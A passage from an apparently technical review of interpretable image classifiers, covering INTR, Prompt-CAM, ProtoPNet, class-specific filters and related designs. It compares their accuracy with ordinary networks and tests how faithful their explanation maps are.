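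The patch scores also have no natural zero. Changing them from 3 and 0 to 0 and −3 lowers both logits by 3, so the probabilities stay the same. With the original scores, class A's lead of 2.1 comes entirely from patch 1. With the new ones, it comes entirely from patch 2, because class B puts more weight on that patch and its score is now negative. Both breakdowns sum to 2.1, so the sum doesn't show which patch was responsible.

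### How an ordinary classifier can ignore its attention

A standard attention classifier has one set of attention weights and a separate weight vector w_c for each class:

z_c = Σ_n α[n] (w_c·v_n)

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this design allows predictions that don't depend on the attention weights. Suppose the network copies the same summary of the whole image, v, into the value of every patch. The logit for class c is then w_c·v whatever the attention weights are. If w_A·v is 3 and w_B·v is 0, the model confidently predicts class A, and its attention map could highlight any patches.

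If every patch held a copy of the same summary, the shared w would give every patch the same score and every class the same logit. The model can classify correctly only if patches have different scores and queries attend to them differently.

Paul and colleagues compared INTR with a version that kept the queries but gave each class its own w_c. In their pictures of the Green Violetear, a hummingbird, INTR's shared vector produced attention that was more distinct and more consistent across photographs. This supports the argument, but the comparison was made by eye and covered only one species.

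### Different attention need not be meaningful

The argument shows that attention must differ between classes, but not that it must fall on informative patches. INTR still uses class-specific weights, but in the attention scores rather than the last layer. Since q_c·k_n equals (W_kᵀ q_c)·x_n, INTR compares every patch with a separate weight vector for each class, as an ordinary classifier does.

A network could exploit this by recognising the bird from the whole image and storing the answer in an empty corner. For a photograph of class A, it would give the corner patch a score of 3 and a key that matches class A's query, and give all the other patches a score of 0. Class A's query would then put 0.9 of its weight on the corner, while class B's might put only 0.2 there. The logits would be 2.7 for class A and 0.6 for class B, as in the table, although the corner shows none of the bird.

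INTR's design doesn't prevent this, because its feature extractor mixes information across the image before the queries attend to it. INTR is built on DETR, an object detector that adds position information to the keys, and this caused a milder version of the problem. Paul and colleagues found that the position information tied the queries to particular places on the grid and produced artefacts, so they removed it.

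Very different attention maps can also produce the same logit. If three patches score 3, 3 and 0, attention weights of (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) both give 2.7. Jain and Wallace used such alternative weights to argue that attention is not an explanation. Paul and colleagues expect that manipulating INTR's attention would change its predictions notably, but it would do so only if it moved weight between patches with different scores.

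The attention is also soft, so INTR detects features class by class without making a hard selection.

### Routes around the final attention map

The proof applies to one attention step on its own. The full INTR has six layers, each with eight attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). The proof still holds for a single step with several heads, because each head has its own patch scores and attention weights, and the logit is the sum over all heads and patches. But other parts of the network can separate the logits even when the attention weights are equal.

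The residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. In the first layer, this adds an amount to each class's logit that is the same for every image. But from the second layer on, the queries already contain information from the image. A class's query could pick up evidence in the fifth layer that makes the class win even if all classes had identical attention in the sixth, which is usually the only layer INTR's heatmaps show.

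The small nonlinear network that processes each query's result after the attention step can also separate the classes. Suppose identical attention gives both classes the same two numbers, (2, 1). The residual connection adds class A's query, (0, −10), to one copy and class B's query, (−10, 0), to the other, which gives (2, −9) and (−8, 1). If the nonlinear network sets negative numbers to zero and the shared vector adds up what is left, the logits are 2 and 1, so class A wins. For an image that gives (1, 2), class B would win. This model classifies images correctly even though both classes have identical attention. The proof rules this out only for the simplified version.

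The queries also exchange information through self-attention, so a class's logit can depend on what the other queries have gathered. Paul and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the features that identify a species depend on which other species it must be distinguished from. They tested this on *Heliconius melpomene*, a butterfly that closely resembles *Heliconius elevatus*. When they set the queries of the other 63 species to zero, INTR's attention moved to small wing markings that biologists use to tell the two apart. Interpreting an INTR map therefore requires knowing which classes the model was choosing between.

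### INTR's accuracy and its head start

Paul and colleagues compared INTR with an ordinary ResNet-50 on eight fine-grained datasets.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | INTR |
|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| CUB birds | 83.8% | 71.8% |
| Butterflies | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Fish | 71.9% | 81.1% |
| Dogs | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Pets | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Cars | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Aircraft | 80.9% | 76.1% |

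INTR was less accurate on six of the eight datasets, with the largest loss on CUB. Paul and colleagues suggest that it has trouble with complex backgrounds and small objects rather than with bird species, because it did well on Birds-525, where many photographs are cropped around the bird. But Birds-525 is so easy that even a large relative increase in errors lowers accuracy only slightly. INTR made about 1.7 times as many errors as ResNet-50 on both CUB and Birds-525.

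INTR also had the advantage of extra training in this comparison. Both models began with weights trained on ImageNet, but INTR's network had then learned object detection on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around everyday objects, including birds, dogs and cars. Paul and colleagues reply that those boxes mark whole objects rather than parts, and that the labels don't distinguish species. But learning to find birds from boxes still helps a network place its attention on the bird. The results don't show how much this training, rather than the class queries, contributed to the maps or to the gain on fish.

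INTR's accuracy on CUB rose with stronger feature extractors, to 78.2% with a small vision transformer and 83.2% with a very large one. Even with the very large one, which was trained on a much bigger version of ImageNet, INTR was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50.

INTR also slows down as the number of classes grows, because it processes every class's query for every image. The slowdown matters little for a few hundred species but more for many thousands of classes.

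### Testing INTR's maps

In deletion and insertion tests on CUB, INTR's maps scored far better than two post-hoc methods, Grad-CAM and RISE. Its deletion score was 0.01, compared with about 0.3 for the others, and its insertion score was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for RISE. However, Paul and colleagues computed all these scores with a ResNet-50, so the results show that INTR's attention falls on regions that matter to a different classifier, but not that INTR's own predictions depend on those regions.

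The deletion score is also surprisingly low. For the area under the curve to be 0.01, the ResNet-50's confidence would have to fall nearly to zero after only about 1% of the image was deleted.

Paul and colleagues tested INTR itself on edited photographs. They removed the red patches from the wings of Red-winged Blackbirds, recoloured the bellies of Baltimore Orioles to match Orchard Orioles, and painted the wings and tails of Scarlet Tanagers red to match Summer Tanagers. INTR changed its prediction for 29 of the 30 edited images. In the examples they show, its attention also changed sharply at the edited parts.

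INTR's predictions clearly depend on these features. But the edits were based on expert descriptions of the species, not on INTR's maps, and any good bird classifier should respond to changes this relevant. A more specific test of the maps would compare the effect of editing highlighted features with the effect of equally visible edits to features the maps don't highlight.

### Prompt-CAM

Prompt-CAM adds class queries to a pretrained vision transformer without changing the transformer's weights. It builds on Visual Prompt Tuning, which adapts a frozen transformer by adding learned vectors, called prompts, to the tokens each layer receives. Visual Prompt Tuning classifies from the class token, with separate weights for each class. Prompt-CAM instead gives each class its own prompt and scores the prompts' outputs with one shared vector.

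In the main version, the class prompts enter only at the last layer. The earlier layers have prompts that aren't specific to any class and only help adapt the transformer to the task. Training adjusts the prompts and the shared vector, which for CUB amount to about 2% of the model's weights.

This arrangement removes one way that evidence missing from the final attention map can affect a class's score in INTR. A class prompt doesn't attend to the image before the last layer, so it can't bring in evidence from earlier layers. The nonlinear network after the attention step remains, and the class prompts can still attend to one another.

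They can also read the class token, which may already encode the image's class, as it usually did in Darcet and colleagues' test on CUB. The token could act like the empty corner in the earlier example, and a reader would not see this because Prompt-CAM's heatmaps cover only the patches.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried adding the class prompts at earlier layers. The earlier they added them, the more the attention spread. On a Red-winged Blackbird, it spread from the red wing patch to the whole bird and then to irrelevant areas. Accuracy also fell steadily. The researchers attribute this to the loss of the prompts that adapt the transformer, and to features in early layers that are too noisy to distinguish the classes.

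### Blurring the attention heads

The proof for Prompt-CAM makes the same simplifications as the one for INTR, so interventions on the full model are more informative. Chowdhury and colleagues developed one to decide which of the last layer's 12 heads to display. It starts with a correctly classified image and works as follows:

1. Replace one head's attention for the correct class with equal weights on all patches, which removes its focus, and recompute the class's score. Do this for each head in turn.
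2. Permanently blur the head whose loss does the least damage.
3. Repeat until blurring any remaining head would change the prediction.

For most CUB species, about four heads were critical. On Northern Cardinals, for example, one of the two most important heads focused on the black markings near the beak and the other on the red breast.

This is better evidence that focused attention matters than the proof is, because it includes the residual connections and nonlinear steps that the proof leaves out. It also means that the model can usually lose the focus of eight heads and still be right, so a display of all 12 maps would include many that the prediction doesn't need. The procedure is less informative about where the evidence is, because if a head focused on a corner that contained a copy of the answer, blurring the head's attention would also change the prediction.

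### Prompt-CAM's deletion and editing tests

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests on CUB. They compared Prompt-CAM with post-hoc maps for a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the output of the same frozen transformer.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-CAM | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.52 |
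| Eigen-CAM | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Prompt-CAM did best on both measures. A difference in overall confidence between the models can't explain this, since a less confident model would score lower on both. But the post-hoc maps explain a different classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that Prompt-CAM's attention explains Prompt-CAM better than a post-hoc map of Prompt-CAM would.

In another test, the researchers removed the red wing patch from a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird. Prompt-CAM then stopped highlighting that spot and predicted "Bronzed Cowbird", a species without the patch. The result matches what Paul and colleagues found with INTR, but it comes from a single image.

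Post-hoc methods can also pick out fine details. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a class activation method that lets users adjust how strongly it compares classes, to highlight either an object's outline or the details that set it apart. Hiding the top 5% of the pixels it highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence more than doing the same with the methods it was compared to. A sharp map of a distinguishing feature therefore does not by itself show that the classifier needed class queries.

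### What Prompt-CAM loses in accuracy

The linear probe is a convenient reference for accuracy because it uses the same frozen transformer, here DINO. The table lists both the results from the first version of the paper (January 2025) and the higher figures from the supplement to the published version.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Prompt-CAM, first version | Prompt-CAM, published supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
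| Birds-525 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| CUB birds | 78.6% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Dogs | 82.4% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| Pets | 92.4% | 87.6% | 91.3% |

The supplement is inconsistent, because its text still gives 71.9% for CUB. If its table is right and the linear probe's results did not change, the loss on dogs shrinks from 5.4 to 1.3 points, while CUB still shows a loss of 5.4 points.

Comparing Prompt-CAM with a linear probe may also understate how much accuracy the constraint loses, because Prompt-CAM can adapt the transformer through its prompts and the probe can't. Visual Prompt Tuning would be a closer comparison, since it has similar prompts but an ordinary final layer.

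Chowdhury and colleagues expected a loss of accuracy. They argue that a model trained only for accuracy will find shortcuts in the data, so making it suitable for analysis means limiting its capacity, which "would unavoidably hurt its classification accuracy". Rudin disputes that such a loss is necessary.

The Prompt-CAM paper supports this view with photographs that the linear probe classified correctly and Prompt-CAM did not. In one, the red breast of a grosbeak is barely visible. In another, a Painted Bunting is far away, poorly lit and of the sex that appears less often in the dataset. The paper concludes that the probe relied on body shape, pose and background, while Prompt-CAM failed because the distinguishing features were hidden.

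These examples fit the explanation but don't establish it. The researchers contrast Prompt-CAM's maps with the probe's, which highlight the same body parts in every species. But the probe's maps show the attention of the class token, which is the same for all classes and doesn't change when the probe is trained, so they would look this way whatever the probe relied on. Photographs with swapped backgrounds, like those Aniraj and colleagues used, would test the explanation directly. If the probe's advantage came from the background, it should shrink or disappear on them.

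Body shape is also legitimate evidence for identifying a species. Paul and colleagues list size and form among the traits birdwatchers use, along with habitat, colour and behaviour. If Prompt-CAM misclassifies a bird that an expert could recognise by its outline, some of the lost accuracy comes from ignoring useful information rather than avoiding shortcuts.

### How much of the loss comes from the constraint

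*CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026) provides a way to test whether the loss is unavoidable. CARE makes predictions the same way as Prompt-CAM, with class prompts and one shared scoring vector, but training adds a second classifier, the "teacher", which reads three layers of the transformer and has ordinary class-specific weights. CARE learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels, and no longer uses the teacher after training. All three models in the table use DINOv2, a stronger transformer than DINO.

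| Dataset | Linear probe | Prompt-CAM | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 89.6% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Dogs | 87.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| Pets | 96.2% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 84.3% | 87.1% |

On CUB, the better transformer raised the linear probe's accuracy by 11 points over the earlier results but Prompt-CAM's by only about one or two, so Prompt-CAM fell further behind, to 15.5 points below the probe. This suggests that Prompt-CAM was not simply copying the answer from the class token, since a model that copied it freely should come closer to the probe's accuracy.

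CARE recovered 4.4 of those points. Nearly all of this gain came from the teacher, which alone raised accuracy to 78.3%. Wen and colleagues also added penalties to make the attention heads sharper and less alike, but without the teacher these lowered accuracy to 73.4%. The size of the gain depends on the settings, which the researchers compared on CUB itself. Other choices of layers and numbers of teacher queries gave 76.6% to 77.1%, still above Prompt-CAM.

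CARE keeps the constraint, so at least part of Prompt-CAM's loss must have come from how it was trained. The remaining 11.1 points might come from the constraint, or better training might recover more of them.

The gain doesn't necessarily mean that CARE relies more on visible features. Its teacher has no shared-vector constraint and can use the background or the bird's overall shape. Training rewards CARE for matching the teacher's predictions by any route, including the class token. The insertion score improved on all three datasets where Wen and colleagues measured it, but the deletion score improved only slightly on pets and dogs and worsened slightly on CUB.

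## Filters and prototypes reserved for one class

INTR and Prompt-CAM give each class its own query, but all the queries attend to the same patch vectors. Other designs reserve some of the network's detectors for each class. In an ordinary convolutional network, a filter in the last layer usually responds to several classes, and each class depends on many filters. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call this filter-class entanglement and try to reduce it during training.

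### The class-specific gate

Liang and colleagues add a matrix G, the class-specific gate, after the last convolutional layer. G has one row per class and one column per filter, and the entry G_ck, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which filter k belongs to class c. Ideally each column would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that every filter belonged to exactly one class. But gradient descent can't easily learn all-or-nothing entries, and similar classes often share features, so the method requires only that the largest entry in each column is 1.

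During training, an image can take two paths through the network. The ungated path is the ordinary network. The gated path multiplies each filter's response by that filter's entry in the row for the image's correct class, then uses the same final layer. If P(y) and P_G(y) are the probabilities that the two paths give the correct class, training minimises the average of

−log P(y) − λ_1 log P_G(y) + λ_2 × (excess of the sum of G over a budget)

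The last term is a sparsity penalty. Without it, every entry of G could be 1, and the two paths would be identical.

In this invented example, a photograph of a plane passes through a network with three filters. The first belongs to "plane", the second to "cat", and the third to both.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the photograph | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gate entry for "plane" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
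| Response after the gate | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Final-layer weight for "plane" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final-layer weight for "cat" | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

With the gate, the logits are 2.5 for "plane" and 0.5 for "cat", so the prediction is right. Without it, filter 2 raises the "cat" logit to 3.5, and the prediction is wrong. Training on the ungated path therefore tends to lower filter 2's response to planes, while training on the gated path makes filters 1 and 3 enough to recognise them.

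The gated path alone would not make filters selective. Its gate depends on the correct label, so the pattern of open filters could reveal the class even if every filter gave the same response to every image, another case of label leakage. The ungated path prevents this because the same filters and final layer must also work without the label.

Because the gate closes most filters, the gated path produces a much weaker gradient than the ungated one. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between the paths. On CIFAR-10, one in three passes through the training data uses the gated path and updates both G and the network's weights, while the other two use the ungated path and update only the weights. After each update of G, the method divides every column by its largest entry and clips the results to between 0 and 1. At test time the correct label is unknown, so the method runs the network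 without the gate.

### Accuracy and selectivity with the gate

Liang and colleagues use mutual information to measure how closely filters correspond to classes. For each filter and class, this is how much knowing the filter's average response reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class. They take each filter's highest value over all classes and average these values over the filters.

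| Data and network | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, with gate | Mutual information, standard training | Mutual information, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 67.8% | 0.551 | 0.626 |

On CIFAR-10, the highest possible score is about 0.325, which is the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a particular class when there are ten equally common classes. The gate therefore raised the score from about a third of the maximum to about half, with no loss of accuracy. For one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same formula has a maximum of about 0.008. The ImageNet scores are much higher than that, so they must come from a different calculation or choice of images and aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores.

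The gate lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.9 points, although Liang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. One likely reason for the drop is that ResNet-18 has 512 filters in its last layer for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own. The entries of the finished gate add up to only about 820, less than one full filter per class. On CIFAR-10 they add up to 64, so each of the 64 filters belongs almost entirely to one class.

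### Masking the filters of one class

A more direct test is to remove a class's filters and see which predictions change. When Liang and colleagues removed every filter in the CIFAR-10 network whose gate entry for "plane" was above 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. When they removed the 10% of filters in the standard network with the highest average response to planes, it still recognised them. Removing the filters for two classes at once gave similar results.

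This intervention shows that the gated network's predictions depend on the filters assigned to each class. The comparison with the standard network is less conclusive, because a filter that responds strongly to planes may respond just as strongly to the other classes. Choosing filters by how much they contribute to the "plane" logit would have been a fairer test.

The assignment also shows little about what in the image made a filter respond. A "plane" filter could detect wings or blue sky. Liang and colleagues examined a version with fixed gates, where each class had six filters of its own. They found that filters for the same class had highly similar weights, while filters for different classes were almost uncorrelated. A class's six filters may therefore provide little more detail than its logit.

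### How ProtoPNet compares patches with prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which links each class's detectors to examples. Every class has ten prototypes, each a learned vector for a part such as a head or a wing, so there are 2,000 prototypes for the 200 bird species in CUB.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a 7×7 grid of vectors v_j. For each prototype p, the model computes the squared distance d_pj to every vector and keeps the highest similarity:

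s_p = max over j of log((d_pj + 1) / (d_pj + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The maximum is again a hard selection: for each prototype, only one of the 49 positions counts. The logit of class c is the weighted sum of all similarities:

z_c = Σ_p w_cp s_p

In one published example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

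Training has three stages:

1. The network and prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. One extra loss pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes its patches away from other classes' prototypes.
2. The method replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same class, so that a person can look at the patch it came from.
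3. Only the final weights learn, with a penalty that pushes the weights on other classes' prototypes towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement in the second stage doesn't change predictions if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9. This is demanding because even strong matches add only a few points each. A woodpecker's head and wing, for example, scored 6.5 and 4.4.

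### ProtoPNet's accuracy and locality

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary version of each network on CUB photographs cropped around the bird.

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

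The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two older networks and lowered that of the other four by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, bases her claim about the accuracy of prototype networks partly on these results. Cropping made the task easier by removing much of the background. On full photographs, three ProtoPNets reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%. Adding their logits raised accuracy to 80.8% but left 30 prototypes per species for a person to inspect.

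ProtoPNet's logit is an exact sum, and each term belongs to one prototype and one grid position. But the network computes each grid vector from a large part of the image, so the terms aren't local. The box drawn around a matching "head" comes from enlarging the 7×7 similarity map, and pixels outside it may also have affected the score. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this misalignment as an open problem, along with redundant prototypes and prototypes that change from one training run to the next. They also note that people may see no likeness between patches that a model scores as similar.

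A prototype assigned to a bird species may show background instead of the bird. In *Diverse by Design* (2026), five of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the American Goldfinch show background and two show a wing. Chen and colleagues had also noticed background prototypes. The training patches nearest to these prototypes usually come from several classes, so they can be found and removed automatically.

### OPAL and fixed prototypes

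Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, simplify the design by fixing the prototypes in advance and training only the network. The model works in four steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution turns the last grid of features into five channels per class.
2. At each position, a softmax over all channels makes their values sum to 1.
3. Max-pooling keeps each channel's largest value and records its position.
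4. The model scales the list of these values to length 1 and predicts the class whose fixed vector is nearest. That vector has equal entries for the class's own five channels and zeros for all others.

Because all the vectors have length 1, the nearest class is the one whose five values have the largest sum. A reader can trace the choice between two classes to ten numbers, each from one position. OPAL's prototypes are fixed directions rather than the vectors of particular training patches, so in this respect they are closer to class-specific filters than to ProtoPNet's prototypes.

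The softmax encourages separation between prototypes but doesn't guarantee it, although Carretero and colleagues argue that it prevents several of them from using the same location. If all five of the correct class's channels had the value 0.2 at every position and all other channels were zero, the scaled list would match the class's vector perfectly and the loss would be as low as possible, even though the five prototypes would be identical. In the published examples, the prototypes do correspond to different parts, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats.

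The table compares accuracy when the underlying network is ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 84.2% | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Pets | 91.0% | 80.9% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 92.1% | 96.1% |

OPAL beat the ordinary network on all five datasets. Across nine networks, it matched or beat the ordinary version in 39 of 45 comparisons and never fell more than one point below it. Some of the largest gains are over weak baselines. On CUB and cars, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% and 71.9%, and OPAL's version reached 80.8% and 84.3%, whereas Paul and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 83.8% and 89.3%. This makes it hard to credit OPAL's gains of 8 and 12 points to the prototypes, though it doesn't show that OPAL lowers accuracy, because the training settings differed.

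The experiments also show that the effect of hard selection on accuracy depends on the rest of the design. Replacing average pooling with max-pooling in the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over the five datasets, while the same change within OPAL raised it by 0.4 points.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Reserving detectors for classes would be easier to justify if networks needed selective detectors anyway. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether they do by changing selectivity during training. Earlier studies had mostly removed selective filters from trained networks, which shows how much a network relies on those filters but not whether it had to learn them.

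They measured a filter's selectivity by its average response to its favourite class, μ_max, and its average response to all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A filter that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Averages of 3 and 1 give 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × average selectivity

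A negative α lowers selectivity and a positive α raises it. They trained 20 networks for each setting and excluded the output layer, because a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective. The table shows the results of lowering selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class set of small photographs.

| Network and data | Usual selectivity | Lowered to about | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
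| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1 point |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. With α = 5, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 25%. In ResNet-20, high values of α also left many filters permanently inactive, but raising selectivity still lowered accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos changed the network to keep those filters active.

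The penalty could have made single filters less selective merely by spreading a class's signal over several of them. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted combinations of filters with the highest selectivity. Averaged over the network, this maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity hadn't merely moved from single filters to combinations of them.

These results show that accurate networks don't need highly selective filters, and so give no reason to expect such filters to appear without a constraint. Selective filters can still help people inspect a network. In the gated CIFAR-10 network, a person can find the filters for "plane" and switch them off, which is harder when the signal is spread over many filters.

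A filter with low selectivity can still be easy to understand. Suppose a filter detects wing bars and responds equally to the half of all bird species that have them. Its selectivity is only about 0.33, but a birdwatcher would understand it at once. A design that reserves each detector for one species would have to learn the same wing-bar detector many times. Carretero and colleagues name the lack of shared prototypes as a limitation of OPAL.

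### Selectivity in the last layers

One defence of the class-specific gate is that it affects only the last convolutional layer, where class information has to be available anyway. The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of that layer's filter outputs, so some combination of filters must separate the classes. Results from Leavitt and Morcos support this. When they searched for class-selective combinations of filters, the highest selectivity they could find in the last two convolutional layers was about the same however strongly they had penalised selectivity. Near the output, the choice is largely whether to put the class signal in single filters or spread it over several.

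Another of their experiments is evidence against the reply. They applied the penalty or reward to only the last three layers, expecting that more selectivity might help there, but accuracy fell as soon as they increased it in either of the two networks they tested. Lowering selectivity there raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and reduced ResNet-20's. They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

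Liang and colleagues also used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and their gate made filters more class-specific without lowering accuracy. The results may conflict because the two methods have different objectives. The selectivity reward is highest when every filter responds to only one class, even if that class is the same for all of them. The gated path must classify each image using the filters open for its class, so it rewards assigning filters to every class. The gate also acts directly on one layer rather than three. The reply therefore holds for this constraint on a ten-class task, but the ImageNet result shows that it can fail when there are more classes than filters.

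### FA-CNN

In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) fix the assignment of feature maps to classes before training their network, FA-CNN. They argue that learning the assignment, as the class-specific gate does, makes convergence harder. FA-CNN's last layer has R maps for each class, and the class's score is the average of those maps over all positions, so there are no final weights to learn.

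In FA-CNN, averaging a class's R maps provably gives exactly the map that Grad-CAM would produce. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how strongly the class score responds to it. In FA-CNN, this weight is the same positive constant for all of the class's own maps and zero for all others, so the weighted sum is just their average. One forward pass therefore gives the maps for every class. The proof shows that the maps add up to the scores, but not that the maps are local.

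The network also tries to keep each channel's meaning stable from layer to layer. Layer L computes

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_(L−1) + (1/L) tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

where F is the layer's ordinary processing, tanh limits its output to between −1 and 1, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, after rescaling, no value changes by more than 1/24 between neighbouring layers of their 24-layer network. The rescaling multiplies layer L's values by L/24, which shrinks the early layers. Without it, the second layer can completely erase what the first one found. In a photograph of a stork, the early "stork" maps respond to the grass, and this response fades only after the ninth layer.

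| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| FA-CNN with an ordinary final layer | 93.8% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

Reserving maps for classes lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.7 and 4.3 points on the other two datasets. FA-CNN was slightly less accurate than a ResNet-18 with standard training, but better training might improve it too. The number of channels is a more serious obstacle. FA-CNN used 600 channels for 100 classes, and at six per class, the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet would require 6,000.

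FA-CNN's maps have no negative values, so they can show evidence for a class but not against it. Farvardin and Chapman think this may be why RISE and an occlusion method did better than FA-CNN in a pixel-removal test when up to 20% of pixels were removed. Those methods can identify pixels that count against the class, and removing such pixels can raise accuracy.

### TTE-CAM

An existing network can provide exact class maps without retraining. *TTE-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) takes a trained network that averages its grid of vectors and then applies a linear layer, and reverses these two steps. This gives each class a map whose average equals the original logit for that class. A ResNet-50 converted this way detected diabetic eye disease with 89.9% accuracy and pneumonia with 95.3%.

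Djoumessi and Berens call the converted network self-explainable because its prediction now comes directly from the maps. But these are the same maps that Zhou and colleagues' method produces, and the underlying vectors haven't changed. On the chest X-rays, only 12% of the activation fell inside the boxes that marked pneumonia, the same share as for the original maps. The coarse grid, which Djoumessi and Berens name as a limitation, may be part of the reason. The network may also rely on evidence outside the boxes, or move evidence from inside them to other positions, and the maps don't show which is happening.

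## Transformers whose attention heads read one position

TTE-CAM's maps don't show how earlier layers moved evidence between positions, and many of the other designs have a similar gap. For example, BLADE's word scores don't show how BERT carried information about "He" into the vector for "go". To close this gap, researchers have used hard attention in every layer of a transformer. If each attention head copies a value from a single position by an explicit rule, a person can follow a prediction back to the input one copy at a time.

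### RASP

A network of this kind behaves like a computer program, and RASP, introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), is a language for writing such programs. Two of its operations, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. A program that reverses the word "hey", with positions numbered 0 to 2, pairs position i with position 2 − i. Position 0 therefore selects only "y", and averaging that single value copies it. Other RASP operations work on each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do.

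*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs written by people into transformer weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained a restricted transformer on examples and then converted its weights into Python code.

### Slots and matching rules

In an ordinary transformer, each position has one vector, and every head adds its output to that vector. The outputs overlap, so they are hard to separate afterwards. In a Transformer Program, each position instead has separate slots, each holding a variable that takes one of k values. At the start, two slots hold the token and its position. Every head then writes its output to a new slot without changing the old ones.

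A head reads three variables, which serve as its query, key and value. It also has a learned rule r, which assigns one key value to each possible query value. At position i, the head works as follows:

1. Look up r(query at i).
2. Find the closest position j whose key equals the result.
3. Copy the value at j into the new slot at i.

If no position matches, the head copies from a marker at the start of the sequence. Theorists call attention that reads only one position unique hard attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes it as the limit of softmax attention when one score far exceeds the others.

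### A program with two heads

Friedman and colleagues trained a small program on sequences of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. If that letter occurred earlier, the program has to output the number that followed it. The correct output for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The program has two layers with one attention head each, and it solved every test sequence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
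|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
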